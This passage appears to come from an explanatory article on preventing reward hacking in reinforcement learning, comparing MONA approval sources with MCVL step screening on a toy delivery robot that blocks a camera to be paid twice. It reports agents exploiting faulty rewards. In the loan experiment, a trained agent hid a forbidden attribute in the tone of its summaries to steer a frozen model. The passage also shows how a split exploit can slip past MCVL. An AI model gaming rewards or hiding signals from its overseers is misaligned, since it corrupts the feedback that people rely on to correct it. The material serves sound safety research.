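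The paper proves that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state, which limits the loss. This is the same single round of improvement that one-step methods make, but over the expert's policy instead of the behaviour policy. If an honest expert would stop on finding the camera blocked, the approval for blocking it is 0.

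Approval may be hard to learn in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the ideal overseer with classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to do the task or to hack. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first and keep MONA for agents whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

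### Why approval from rollouts brings the exploit back

One way to automate approval is to let another policy finish the run after each action and use its return as the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting, with a frozen copy of the model making the final decision, multi-step hacking returned. The trained agent hid the forbidden attribute in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions responded to that tone. Freezing the copy prevented it from learning to cooperate, but the trained agent could still learn how to steer it.

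In the delivery example, suppose the rollout policy delivers twice whenever it finds the camera blocked. After the robot blocks the camera, the rollout earns a reward of 2 on the next step, so blocking gets an approval of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the same value Q-learning would have calculated. The robot now prefers blocking to an honest delivery, even though it optimises only one step ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues list several sources of approval, which become less safe as they depend more on outcomes. Applied to the delivery example, they could give these results:

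| Source of the approval | Approval for blocking | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the job honestly | 0 | Honest delivery |
| The overseer judges how useful blocking would be to the robot and sees no good use | 0 | Honest delivery |
| A prediction market whose traders foresee the double delivery | Up to 1.8 | Probably the exploit |
| Rollouts by a policy that stops in B | 0 | Honest delivery |
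| Rollouts by a policy that delivers twice in B | 1.8 | Exploit |
| The value of the best policy under the faulty reward | 1.8 | Exploit |

The last row matches another theorem in the paper. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. So short-sighted optimisation need not limit what an agent can achieve, but when the original reward is faulty, the optimal policy may be the exploit.

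Rollouts do give a reviewer one advantage, because each one that starts after the robot blocks the camera records the complete exploit, and someone could read that record before the approval affects training. Using only the return discards that record.

### Screening each step before the learner uses it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, keep the learner's long horizon and control which experiences it learns from. Their method, MCVL, can be added to off-policy learners such as Q-learning. It first trains a Q-function and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, on a set of experiences that contain no hacking.

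When a new step arrives, MCVL compares its reward with the model's prediction. If the two are close, the step enters the training data without further checks. Otherwise, MCVL does the following:

1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the usual starting states, in the environment or a model of it.
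3. It scores each run with the current reward model and Q-function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It accepts the new step only if the policy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. After a rejection, it discards the step and resets the environment.

The score for a run of *n* steps is

Σ γᵗ × predicted reward at step *t* + γⁿ × Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum covers the first *n* steps. If the score is always within ε of the true expected return, accepting a step lowers that return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, because the two scores can be wrong by ε in opposite directions. The bound can be loose. With the paper's usual settings of γ = 0.95 and *n* = 30, an error of 0.05 in every predicted reward already allows ε to reach about 0.79.

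Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm got a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps in a row, although its job was to reach a target elsewhere. The ordinary learner found this exploit, and MCVL filtered it out. Over ten seeds per task, MCVL performed about as well on the intended goal as a learner trained with the true reward. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

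A simpler method achieves much of this success without screening. It freezes the initial reward model and trains on its predictions, and it did as well as the learner with the true reward on five of the seven tasks. In the delivery example, a frozen model that predicted 1 for a double delivery would have the same effect as correcting the reward to 1. The simpler method failed badly on a task where the initial model was wrong, but MCVL still did well.

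MCVL evaluates a whole policy, so it can catch a joined strategy before the learner adopts it. Suppose it receives the delivery log one step at a time, always scores policies from A, and initially predicts a reward of 1 for a double delivery. If the setup run comes first, the blocking step enters the data without a check because its reward of 0 matches the prediction. The double delivery then earns 2 instead of the predicted 1, which triggers a check. The policy trained with the double delivery blocks the camera, delivers twice, and scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The policy trained without it delivers honestly and scores 1, so MCVL rejects the double delivery.

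If the exploit run comes first, the double delivery still triggers a check, but the data contain no way to get from A to B, so both policies deliver honestly and score 1. MCVL therefore accepts the step, and its reward model learns to predict a reward of 2. When the blocking step arrives later with its expected reward of 0, MCVL accepts it without a check, and the learner then has both halves of the exploit.

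Opryshko and colleagues saw a related failure in preliminary experiments. After rejecting one hacking step, MCVL sometimes missed a second in the same run because no steps in the data connected the second one to the start. Resetting the environment solved that problem, but it would not help with a logged exploit run that begins in B. Checking every step, including unsurprising ones, would not be enough either, because the updated reward model would score the exploit at 1.8. If the reward model stayed frozen at its original prediction of 1, a check on the blocking step would score the exploit at 0.9, and MCVL would reject the step. But the frozen model could not learn about new, legitimate rewards.
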